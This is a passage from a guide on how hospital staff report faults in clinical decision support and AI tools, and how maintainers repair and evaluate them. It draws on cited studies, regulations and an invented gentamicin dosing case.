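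| A suspected recurring fault | The named person who maintains the system | The same day, with a reply within one working day | A warning to users, who check the affected kind of case by hand |
| An unsafe suggestion that may harm others now | The senior person on shift and the on-call system manager, by telephone | At once, with the written form afterwards | Staff stop using the recommendation for everyone it might endanger, and look for people it has already affected |

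The reporter can choose a level without knowing the cause, by asking whether the same thing could happen to somebody else and whether it could happen before anyone reads an ordinary report. If a system makes 200 recommendations a day and a fault spoils one in 50, it will make 12 more wrong recommendations while a report waits over a three-day weekend.

Staff who are unsure whether a report is urgent should telephone, because a serious report protects nobody while it sits unread in an inbox. Some urgent calls will turn out to be mistaken, but the person who answers can downgrade them within minutes.

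### A short report form

The form below has seven questions, answered using an invented case in which a pharmacist at an American hospital reviews a software tool's advice on antibiotic doses. Creatinine is a waste product in the blood, and a high level usually means the kidneys are working poorly.

| Question | Answer (invented case) |
|---|---|
| What did the system recommend? | At 09:20, gentamicin 400 mg every 24 hours for the patient in bed 12. |
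| What information did it appear to have used? | A weight of 80 kg and a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL from a clinic visit three weeks ago. Both were on the screen. |
| What was missing or wrong? | The patient arrived from another hospital last night. A scanned letter gives yesterday's creatinine as 3.1. |
| How do you know? | I read the letter, and our laboratory measured 3.2 at 10:05. I suspect that the tool cannot read scanned results, but I have not confirmed this. |
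| What did you do? | I overrode the recommendation and called the physician, who chose another antibiotic. The patient received no gentamicin. |
| What harm did it do, or could it have done? | None this time. The dose could have damaged the patient's kidneys further, and his hearing. |
| Which version of the system was it? | Dosing tool 4.2, rules dated 3 March (filled in automatically). |

Staff may be unable to answer the second question, but "I couldn't tell" is still useful because maintainers learn from it that the screen omits something users need. The pharmacist separates her measurement from her suspicion under "How do you know?", as the technician did in her note about the pump.

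A report about a language model's answer should include the full question, any documents the user supplied, the full reply and the name of the model. The same question can produce a different answer an hour later, so the maintainers may be unable to reproduce the problem without the original text.

A colleague remembers a similar case last week, and three more transfers are due that afternoon, so the pharmacist goes beyond a note on one patient and phones the on-call system manager. They agree that pharmacists will look up the latest creatinine by hand before any transferred patient receives a dose based on the tool's advice. A pharmacist also checks the transferred patients who are already taking gentamicin. The tool stays on for everyone else because the danger seems confined to transfers. If nobody could tell which patients were at risk, switching it off would be safer.

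### How recording fails

Most overrides never lead to a report like this one. What remains is the override reason, and it is often worthless.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians had to choose an entry from a menu, but for 37.7% of overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected". Another 43% were marked "Physician Approved Override", which records who made the decision but not why. Physicians added free text to only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment, and some of those comments were no more informative than "allowed by doctor".

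The menu was also at fault because, apart from "Other", it had no entry for recording that an alert was wrong. The remaining entries described somebody's review, judgement or approval. Almost 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and physicians saw false ones every day. Some appeared because the software counted medicines the patient no longer took, and others because a physician had combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner.

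Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, so the missing reasons do not show that the physicians were careless with their patients. The 79% is not an estimate for all 4.2 million, because the pharmacists examined similar numbers of most alert types. For the two kinds of drug allergy alert, they judged nearly half of the overrides inappropriate. But they had only the patient's record, and may have judged an override inappropriate when the physician had a good reason and did not write it down. Poor override reasons also make it harder to measure override precision.

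#### Comments that someone could use

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 American primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a physician opened the patient's chart. It recommended a drug and blocked the screen until the physician accepted the recommendation, postponed it or gave a reason for overriding it. The alert fired 1,243 times. Physicians overrode it 742 times and wrote 98 comments.

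Many of the published comments describe a specific problem. One physician wrote "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had reacted to this class of drug with dangerous swelling. Others wrote "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and "home BP excellent". Some said they were the wrong person to ask ("Not PCP", meaning not the patient's primary care physician). Others objected to the timing, including one who had never met the patient and one who demanded in capital letters that the hospital remove an alert that stopped them from starting a visit.

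The fixed reasons contained far less information. Physicians could choose to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart, discuss the matter with the patient, order a different dose, or select "other". The first four accounted for 89% of overrides, but they described only what the physician planned to do, so the designers could not have learned from them that a patient did not have kidney disease.

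The form alone can't be given credit for the better comments, because the American physicians faced one carefully designed alert in a trial, whereas the Saudi hospitals generated more than three alerts for every inpatient prescription. People who are interrupted less often may have more patience to explain themselves. Even in the American study, physicians postponed the alert 182 times by choosing "remind me next visit", which required no explanation. Samal and colleagues suggest that some may have chosen it to avoid explaining their decision.

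### When to use a list and when to ask for text

Choosing from a list of override reasons takes one click and produces numbers that an organisation can compare from month to month. But the list covers only the reasons its designers thought of, and these may be poorly chosen. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found 177 different reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts at 10 American sites (*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, 2019). One site offered three and another 100, and some had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three groups of reasons accounted for 78% of overrides: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

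Free text can contain a fact nobody anticipated, but it takes longer to write and somebody has to read it. The two Saudi hospitals recorded about 4,500 overrides a day. At ten seconds each, commenting on every override would have taken more than 12 hours of staff time a day.

A combination would probably work better than either alone, although neither of the two hospital studies nor the survey of 10 sites tested this one:

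- For a common alert with low stakes, offer four or five reasons written for that alert. They should include "the information is wrong or out of date", "the system lacks a fact about this patient" and "I am not the right person". Do not require any text.
- If someone chooses one of those three reasons, open a single line asking what is wrong or missing, or who should receive the alert.
- If a wrong override could cause serious harm, as with a severe allergy, require both a reason and a line of text.
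- If the reason is a promise, such as repeating a test, let the person order the test from the same screen. Wright and colleagues note that such promises otherwise depend on a separate step after the alert has gone.
- Add a button that opens the full report form, with the case and the system version already filled in.

Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason" entry, tailoring the list to each type of alert, training staff and guaranteeing confidentiality. If the entry is removed without the other changes, users might just choose "Physician Approved Override" instead. An honest "no time to answer" is more useful than an invented reason, because the organisation can then count how many explanations it is missing.

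An override reason is also a poor place to record a fact about a patient, because Wright and colleagues found that other users often cannot see it. The alert in the kidney study was designed to recommend a different drug for patients with a recorded ACE inhibitor allergy, so the comment about angioedema may mean that nobody had entered the reaction as an allergy. Unless someone added the reaction to the allergy list, the next prescriber could receive the same advice without seeing the comment.

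### What makes people report

Staff are more likely to report a problem if reporting takes little effort, if they do not expect to suffer for it, and if someone responds. The effort depends largely on how the reporting software is designed. It can fill in the time, the version and the recommendation, so that staff answer only the questions that need a person.

Protecting people who report problems is harder. In the survey of American nurses described earlier, a third were less willing to report a near miss involving AI. Aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s and still uses the solution it found.

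#### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain for a similar reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting reports of such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

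A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip. The reports are confidential but not anonymous, so NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter with questions about missing facts. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. A pilot who reports within 10 days, with the stamped strip as proof of the report, can also avoid a fine or suspension for the violation itself if it was unintentional and the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years. The FAA may still record that a violation occurred.

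NASA cannot order a repair, but when analysts see a hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can remove it. NASA also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter. Because people choose what to report, no one can use the database to calculate how often a problem occurs.

A hospital could copy much of this. A patient safety team, rather than the reporter's manager, could receive the form, ask the reporter any questions, and remove the name before passing the report to the software's maintainers. Confidentiality is weaker on a small ward, where everybody knows which pharmacist was on duty, so the hospital must also promise in writing not to discipline people for honest reports. The confidential route is too slow for the third level of urgency, when a pharmacist thinks a tool is about to harm the next patient. She has to phone somebody and give her name.

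#### Whether an answer helps

Health workers often say that a lack of feedback discourages them from reporting incidents. Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Both groups named lack of feedback more often than any other barrier (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). The survey covered hospital incidents in general, not AI, and because it relied on what people said about their motives, it could not show that feedback would lead them to report more.

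There is little good experimental evidence on how to increase incident reporting in health care. Parmelli and colleagues found only four eligible studies for their Cochrane review *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (2012), and these were too weak to support conclusions for practice.

Replying to the reporter is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and can improve the report. The first reply should name the person handling the report and ask for any missing information. A later reply should explain what the maintainers found and decided, even if they are changing nothing. If the pharmacist was wrong about the scanned letter, she needs to know, or she will repeat the explanation to colleagues.

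### Reporting outside the organisation

Several hospitals may use the same faulty product, and each may see the fault only once or twice. The first outside report should normally go to the manufacturer, which can compare complaints and warn other customers, so a hospital should have the manufacturer's contact details and an emergency telephone number before it switches a system on.

#### Medical-device regulators

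If the software is a medical device, a report may also be compulsory. Under US federal rules, a hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer within the same period. Individual clinicians can report to the FDA voluntarily through its MedWatch programme.

Manufacturers have wider duties. They must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again, all within 30 days. The deadline is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. In the invented gentamicin case, the patient was unharmed, so the hospital would have no duty to tell the FDA. The manufacturer might have one, but only if the tool counted as a device and someone had told the manufacturer about the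 problem.

Some decision support software that lets clinicians check the basis of its advice falls outside the FDA's definition of a medical device. Before an incident occurs, the hospital should therefore ask the supplier whether the product counts as a device.

In the European Union, medical device manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

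#### Voluntary reporting in American hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance advises hospitals to treat unsafe recommendations, sharp drops in performance after an update, and biased outputs as patient safety events, even when they cause only a near miss. Staff should record these events in the hospital's existing incident system. The hospital can then send details, without patients' identities, to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports in confidence. For regulated devices, the guidance refers hospitals to the FDA's reporting channels. It also advises hospitals to create a process for reporting errors to their leaders and suppliers.

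The guidance calls this reporting "blinded" because the independent body shares the lessons without revealing which hospital they came from. That would address the weakness that the TWA crash exposed, where one organisation learned of a danger and another did not. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI argue that a voluntary system lets hospitals learn from each other without the burden of new regulation. But a hospital can decline to take part, and the guidance sets no deadlines for reports. Report counts also could not show which of two products is safer, since a product with many reports may simply have more conscientious users.

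The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to report serious incidents. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable.

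The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must then act within seven days, according to activeMind.legal's reprint of the law, *Article 73*.

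These limits make dates important. The draft template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the manufacturer learned that it was reportable. An employer's own form should record at least the first two. The template also distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, so a provider can give a warning before finishing its investigation.

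Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amending law described earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act, including the one with the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter that contains Article 73. On a plain reading, the reporting duty therefore has little practical effect until those rules apply, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

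Even then, Article 73 will add little for most clinical errors, because for AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries remain under the device rules. Article 26, which is also postponed, will require a hospital or agency that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Until that duty applies, a European employer whose decision support is not a medical device may have no obligation under the Act to tell anyone about an unsafe suggestion, so its contract with the supplier should include one.

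## Turning reports into repairs and testing the effect

The people who maintain a system learn from a report that something went wrong in at least one case. They still have to find the cause, fix it and check that decisions improved. Several hospitals and one network of clinics have published accounts of this work. Most of these accounts concern rule-based alerts, and few measured much beyond how often the alerts appeared.

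### From report to repair

The steps below combine those accounts with ordinary software practice. The example continues the invented case of the dosing tool that recommended gentamicin based on a three-week-old creatinine result. Pharmacists keep looking up the latest result by hand until the repair has been shown to work.

1. Group the reports. Put reports together if they could share a cause, even if they come from different wards. The pharmacist's report and the case her colleague remembered both concern transferred patients. Override comments can join the same group. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise such comments. A person should still read any comment that mentions harm, because a summary may leave out something that only one user wrote.
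2. Reproduce the fault. Enter the same record in a test copy of the system, then change one fact at a time. If the tool gives a safe answer once somebody types in yesterday's creatinine, its arithmetic is sound and the trouble lies in the information it received.
3. Find the cause, which may lie in the data, the logic, the model, the display, the workflow or a policy.
4. Choose a repair. Prefer one that also covers similar failures. Software that reads scanned letters would help only with letters, whereas an age limit on creatinine results would protect every patient whose latest result is missing.
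5. Test the repair on past cases, including ordinary ones that the old version got right.
6. Release it to a few wards first, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.
7. Tell the reporters what the maintainers found, and tell all users what has changed.
8. Watch for new errors, especially errors of the opposite kind.

The third step takes the most judgement, because a single wrong dose can have several causes at once.

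| Cause | How it might look in the gentamicin case | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The other hospital's result exists only as a scanned image | Have that hospital send its results electronically |
| Logic | The rule accepts a creatinine result of any age | Set an age limit, after which the tool asks for a new test |
| Model | Does not apply, because the tool follows fixed rules, but a trained model might have learned from too few transferred patients | Retrain the model on suitable cases, or stop using it for this group |
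| Display | The screen shows the result in large type and its date in small type | Show the age of the result beside the dose |
| Workflow | Pharmacists request a dose before the first blood test is ready | Move the dosing step to after the test |
| Policy | Hospital rules let staff treat transferred patients without a new test | Require a test, with an exception for emergencies |

It is useful to ask early on what changed shortly before the first report. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns in different organisations. Alerts broke when somebody updated the codes for drugs or tests, upgraded the software, or moved alerts between computing environments. Other alerts were badly designed from the start.

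For the fifth step, suppose the team replays 50 past cases in which the tool suggested an unsafe dose from an outdated result, and 400 in which its dose was right. If the tool can't use results more than 24 hours old, it avoids 48 of the 50 unsafe doses but gives no dose in 60 of the other 400 cases. With a 48-hour limit, it avoids 45 unsafe doses and gives no dose in 18 of the 400. Ordinary cases are far more common at work than in this test, so the 24-hour limit would delay many treatments for each extra unsafe dose it prevented. The team chooses 48 hours and keeps all 450 cases to replay after every later update.

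If the system contains a language model, the team should replay each case several times, because the answer can vary between runs. A model that recommends a safe dose in 19 of 20 runs would still recommend an unsafe one for about one in 20 such patients.

Telling users about the repair helps them make accurate decisions, because they may otherwise keep overriding the system too often. The team in the earlier example caught 60% of the system's errors and wrongly overrode 5% of its correct recommendations. If a repair halved the system's error rate from 10% to 5% and the team went on overriding as before, its final error rate would be 6.75%, compared with 5% if it followed every recommendation. Similarly, pharmacists who have learned to distrust the tool's doses for transferred patients need to know when the problem has been fixed.

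### Finding faults in override comments

Staff who override an alert often write comments as though somebody will read them, but in many hospitals nobody does. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Massachusetts, a student researcher noticed by chance that some of these comments sounded exasperated, and colleagues found that some of the alerts that prompted them were broken. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched the group's comments systematically for signs of faulty alerts (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

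Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules each produced at least one alert that a user saw. Aaron and colleagues examined the 120 rules that had received ten or more comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer assessed the conclusions. The researchers called a rule broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic, and improvable if the logic worked as written but ignored an important fact in the patient's record.

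By these definitions, 62 of the 120 rules were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were sound. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of all 282. The share of all rules that were faulty could be higher, since nobody checked the 162 with fewer comments. But a rule counted as broken after a single misfire, so the figures are a poor measure of how often each rule went wrong.

The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert was supposed to appear when a patient on digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A physician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The maintainers found that the alert also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After they changed the logic, the alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

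Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol. The drug database listed carvedilol under a separate heading that the rule did not include. A third alert recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, although some of them used it only as eye drops. That rule lacked context because it had no information about how patients took the drug.

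#### Three ways to decide what to read first

An organisation with thousands of comments may have to choose which alerts to investigate first. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules in three ways and compared each ranking with the reviewers' verdicts.

The first method used the share of a rule's alerts that received any comment. The second used the share of a rule's comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list suggesting annoyance. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from examples which words tend to occur in which kind of text. The researchers trained it on ten comments per rule, after one of them had marked each comment as worth investigating or not.

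| Ranked by | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with annoyed wording | 16 | 72% |
| Share of comments the classifier flagged | 17 | 74% |
| Random order | 12 or 13 on average | 50% |

Ranking rules by the share of their alerts that received a comment was no better than random order at finding faulty ones, and the top 20 contained fewer faulty rules than a random 20 would on average. Aaron and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that people also comment on alerts that work properly, for example to justify an exception for one patient. Another is that a broken alert may appear hundreds of times a week while most users close it without commenting. In both cases, the wording of the comments is more informative than their frequency.

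The two better methods may look stronger here than they would elsewhere, because the researchers refined their list of annoyed words on comments from the same hospital group, and the person who trained the classifier also judged whether the rules were faulty. The classifier needed much more preparation than the word list and found only one more faulty rule in the top 20.

Partners didn't end up needing either method to choose which comments to read, because they were few and short enough to read in full. The 120 rules had received 36,369 comments in about 22 months, or roughly 55 a day, with an average length of 25 characters. The maintainers now receive a daily email with all the previous day's comments, and those that express annoyance are highlighted. This works only if staff write intelligible comments. It would have achieved little in the two Saudi hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues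 studied, where most of the free text was meaningless.

Comments can reveal that an alert has been broken since its first day, which monitoring for sudden changes in the number of alerts would miss. But users cannot comment on an alert that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often last a long time. Aaron and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods together. Partners also monitors how often each alert appears and tracks changes to the rules and to the codes they use.

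### What dashboards missed at the Mayo Clinic

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, started from the number of overrides instead. They reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt users' work at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies.

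Eleven of the 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of the overrides. Eight had been appearing at a steady rate, and the other three had become much more frequent. The researchers showed these trends to a panel of more than 30 physicians, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff, who could discuss many alerts in a single meeting.

The most frequent alert told staff that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and users overrode it 99% of the time. The panel explained that physicians often opened the medicines list before the pharmacists had finished their part. The alert could therefore be accurate and still reach someone who had no reason to act on it. A developer who took the 99% as an error rate would try to make the alert more accurate instead of changing when it appears or who sees it.

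#### An alert with sound logic

One of the three growing alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Its overrides rose steeply in April 2023, mostly at one site, until it accounted for almost a tenth of all overridden alerts. The panel did not recognise the alert, so the researchers set up two groups to investigate.

The technical group examined the alert's triggers and its intended users. It found no error in the logic and no change to the software during the six months. Anyone who had stopped there could have concluded that the alert was working as designed and closed the matter.

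The second group, which included clinicians and managers from the affected site, found several causes. The Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and now required masks only around high-risk patients. Infection-control staff had originally wanted the alert to survey patients, but somebody had later changed it to interrupt nurses and physicians as well. Bedside nurses at the site thought checking isolation rules was not their job. Many were new, and they were caring for unusually complex patients.

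No dashboard recorded the change in masking policy or what the nurses believed their job was. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting anybody. They investigated the problem well, but they report no before-and-after figures for the recommended change, so it remains untested.

Ranking alerts by overrides finds common nuisances, but a dangerous alert that appears ten times a month will never reach the top eleven. The researchers also excluded every alert that a user had acted on, so they could not have found wrong advice that staff followed.

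### What redesigns have achieved

After a redesign, staff may see fewer alerts, make better decisions or have healthier patients. An organisation has to measure these separately, because one can improve without the others.

#### Fewer alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee asked its staff to improve its alerts in a programme called Clickbusters. According to VUMC (2022), physicians, nurses and pharmacists each signed up to review an alert and could win prizes based on their overall effect on the system. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* outlines the ten-step process. Participants studied the alert's data and the medical evidence, discussed possible improvements with the people affected, made the changes in a test environment, tested them and evaluated the result.

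*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that after two rounds, participants had reviewed 84 alerts and the number of alerts shown each week had fallen by more than 70,000, or 15%. This reduction saves staff a great deal of clicking, but it doesn't show whether they now respond better to the remaining alerts, or whether some of the lost alerts would have prevented harm.

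A repair can also be correct without noticeably reducing the number of alerts. When Partners stopped showing its cyclosporine alert for patients who used only eye drops, the total number of alerts did not fall significantly.

#### Better decisions

*Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised comparison of two alerts that recommended a beta blocker, one commercial and one with an enhanced design. Clinicians adopted 66 of the 106 enhanced alerts and 17 of the 59 commercial ones, where adopting meant only that they did not dismiss the alert outright. They prescribed the drug after 15 of the enhanced alerts and none of the commercial ones. The enhanced design did better, but fewer than a quarter of its adopted alerts led to a prescription, so a hospital that counted adoptions would have greatly overestimated the effect on treatment.

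The largest study of decisions comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to review the clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician still makes the decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician may ignore, and the clinician must read a red warning before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the design changed as staff tested and used it:

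- In the first version, clinicians had to request advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically.
- Penda at first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so the check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a field in the record.
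- Early versions showed nothing when the tool had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way. The green mark ended the wait.
- In surveys and discussions, clinicians raised problems with the warnings. Penda then changed its instructions to the model so that it would not request tests that the clinics did not have.
- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had become slow once many people were using it. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds.

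Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", recording the warnings it would have given without showing them. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the study's main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

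In the first month, while Penda was still refining the warnings and speeding up the tool, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The study cannot show how much of the larger reduction in the main period came from these refinements, because when that period began Penda also started coaching clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and showed clinicians how they ranked in acting on red warnings. The study also did not compare the new design with the old one, because its comparison group saw no AI advice.

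The ranking used the share of visits that ended with a red verdict from the tool. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red verdict on the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green one. But more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no significant error, so a clinician could improve in the ranking by giving in to a mistaken warning.

The study calls for some caution for other reasons too. Reviewers judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

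#### Better outcomes for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that examined patient outcomes. The researchers assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. This time, clinicians had no extra incentives to use it.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan if the clinician had the tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the range extended from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to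 one more, so the trial does not establish any benefit to patients.

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so better decisions could do little to improve their health within two weeks. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer than failure to recover. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on such events. A single hospital that repairs one alert cannot run a trial that large. It can measure decisions carefully and watch for serious harm, but it should not claim on that basis that patients are healthier.

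The choice of patient measure also matters, because a clinic that counted returning patients as successes could reward bad prescribing. In the earlier study, Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (8%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because some wanted an antibiotic they did not need.

### Why overrides make poor training data

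Developers can retrain a model on the decisions in an override log, counting each override and each accepted recommendation as the right answer. Nobody has to review the cases, but this method assumes that staff are always right.

In the earlier example, the system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Staff override 105 and are right about 60 of them.

| Staff decision | Cases | Right answer enters the data | Wrong answer enters the data |
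|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 105 | 60 | 45 |
| Accept | 895 | 855 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | 85 |

The 45 false corrections would train the model to stop giving good advice. The 40 unnoticed errors would be fed back to the model as confirmed successes, which could make it more confident in the mistakes that staff miss.

The first team's 85 wrong answers are fewer than the system's original 100, so retraining on all 1,000 decisions might still help a little. But the result depends on the staff. The second team in that example was right in only 15 of its 105 overrides, so the data would contain 175 wrong answers. If developers retrained only on the overridden cases, 43% of the answers would be wrong even with the first team.

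The same data would also make a poor test. Measured against the first team's decisions, a flawless new model would appear wrong in 85 of 1,000 cases, while a model that copied all of the team's mistakes would score 100%.

Real overrides are no more reliable than those in the example. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts alone. With ranges this wide, no single correction factor could turn a log of overrides into a set of right answers.

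In a study by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings that AI Consult gave clinicians at Penda. They rated 92% of the warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 fully and departed from the other 805 at least in part, and the experts considered only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions justified. Even if all 284 were departures, the other 521 departures (65%) were unjustified in the experts' view. Training the next model on what clinicians did after these warnings would have taught it many of their omissions.

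#### When a correct override teaches the wrong lesson

An override can also be right for a reason that is missing from the data. Suppose two patients have identical blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results, but one has a dialysis catheter that the system does not record. A nurse correctly withholds a large volume of fluid from that patient. If developers add her decision to the training data without adding the catheter, the model may learn to withhold fluid from other patients with the same readings, including those who need it. The repair is to add the catheter as an input, as described in the third step of the sequence.

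An override doesn't always mean that the system was wrong. In the kidney disease study by Samal and colleagues, the most common override reason, chosen 283 times out of 742, was that the physician would repeat the blood pressure measurement. That response postpones the decision and doesn't show whether the recommended drug was right.

Outcomes can mislead in a similar way. If staff respond to a sepsis warning by treating the patient early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. Retraining on such records would make the system less likely to give the warnings that helped most.

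A safer approach is to use overrides to decide which cases to review. A case should enter the training data only after independent reviewers have established the right answer. Developers should set some reviewed cases aside for testing and never train on them. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a related method at Vanderbilt, in which software suggested changes to alert rules based on how users had responded to the alerts. Experts then checked the suggestions, and the changes they approved would have removed an estimated 9.3% of alerts, although this figure again measures the number of alerts and not the quality of decisions.

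### Checking the recommendations that staff accepted

Reviewing all 105 overrides would show which 60 were good and which 45 were bad, but it would miss the 40 errors that staff accepted, because those cases are not in the override log. To find them, somebody has to review accepted recommendations as well.

The 895 accepted cases contain 40 errors, or about 4.5%, so a random sample of 200 would contain about nine. If reviewers found exactly nine, the 95% interval would run from roughly 2.5% to 8%, or about 25 to 70 unnoticed errors among the 895.

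This range is wide, but it lets the reviewers estimate the catch rate. They know that staff caught 60 errors, so the rate is 71% if staff missed 25 and 46% if they missed 70. Without the sample, the hospital would have no estimate of how many errors staff missed.

The sample should be random, because managers who pick interesting cases will find more errors than is typical. It should also include cases where the system raised no concern. At Penda, reviewing only the warnings would have missed the 21% of visits that had a diagnostic error despite a green verdict. Reviewers should record their own answer before seeing the recommendation, or they may accept the same mistakes that staff did.

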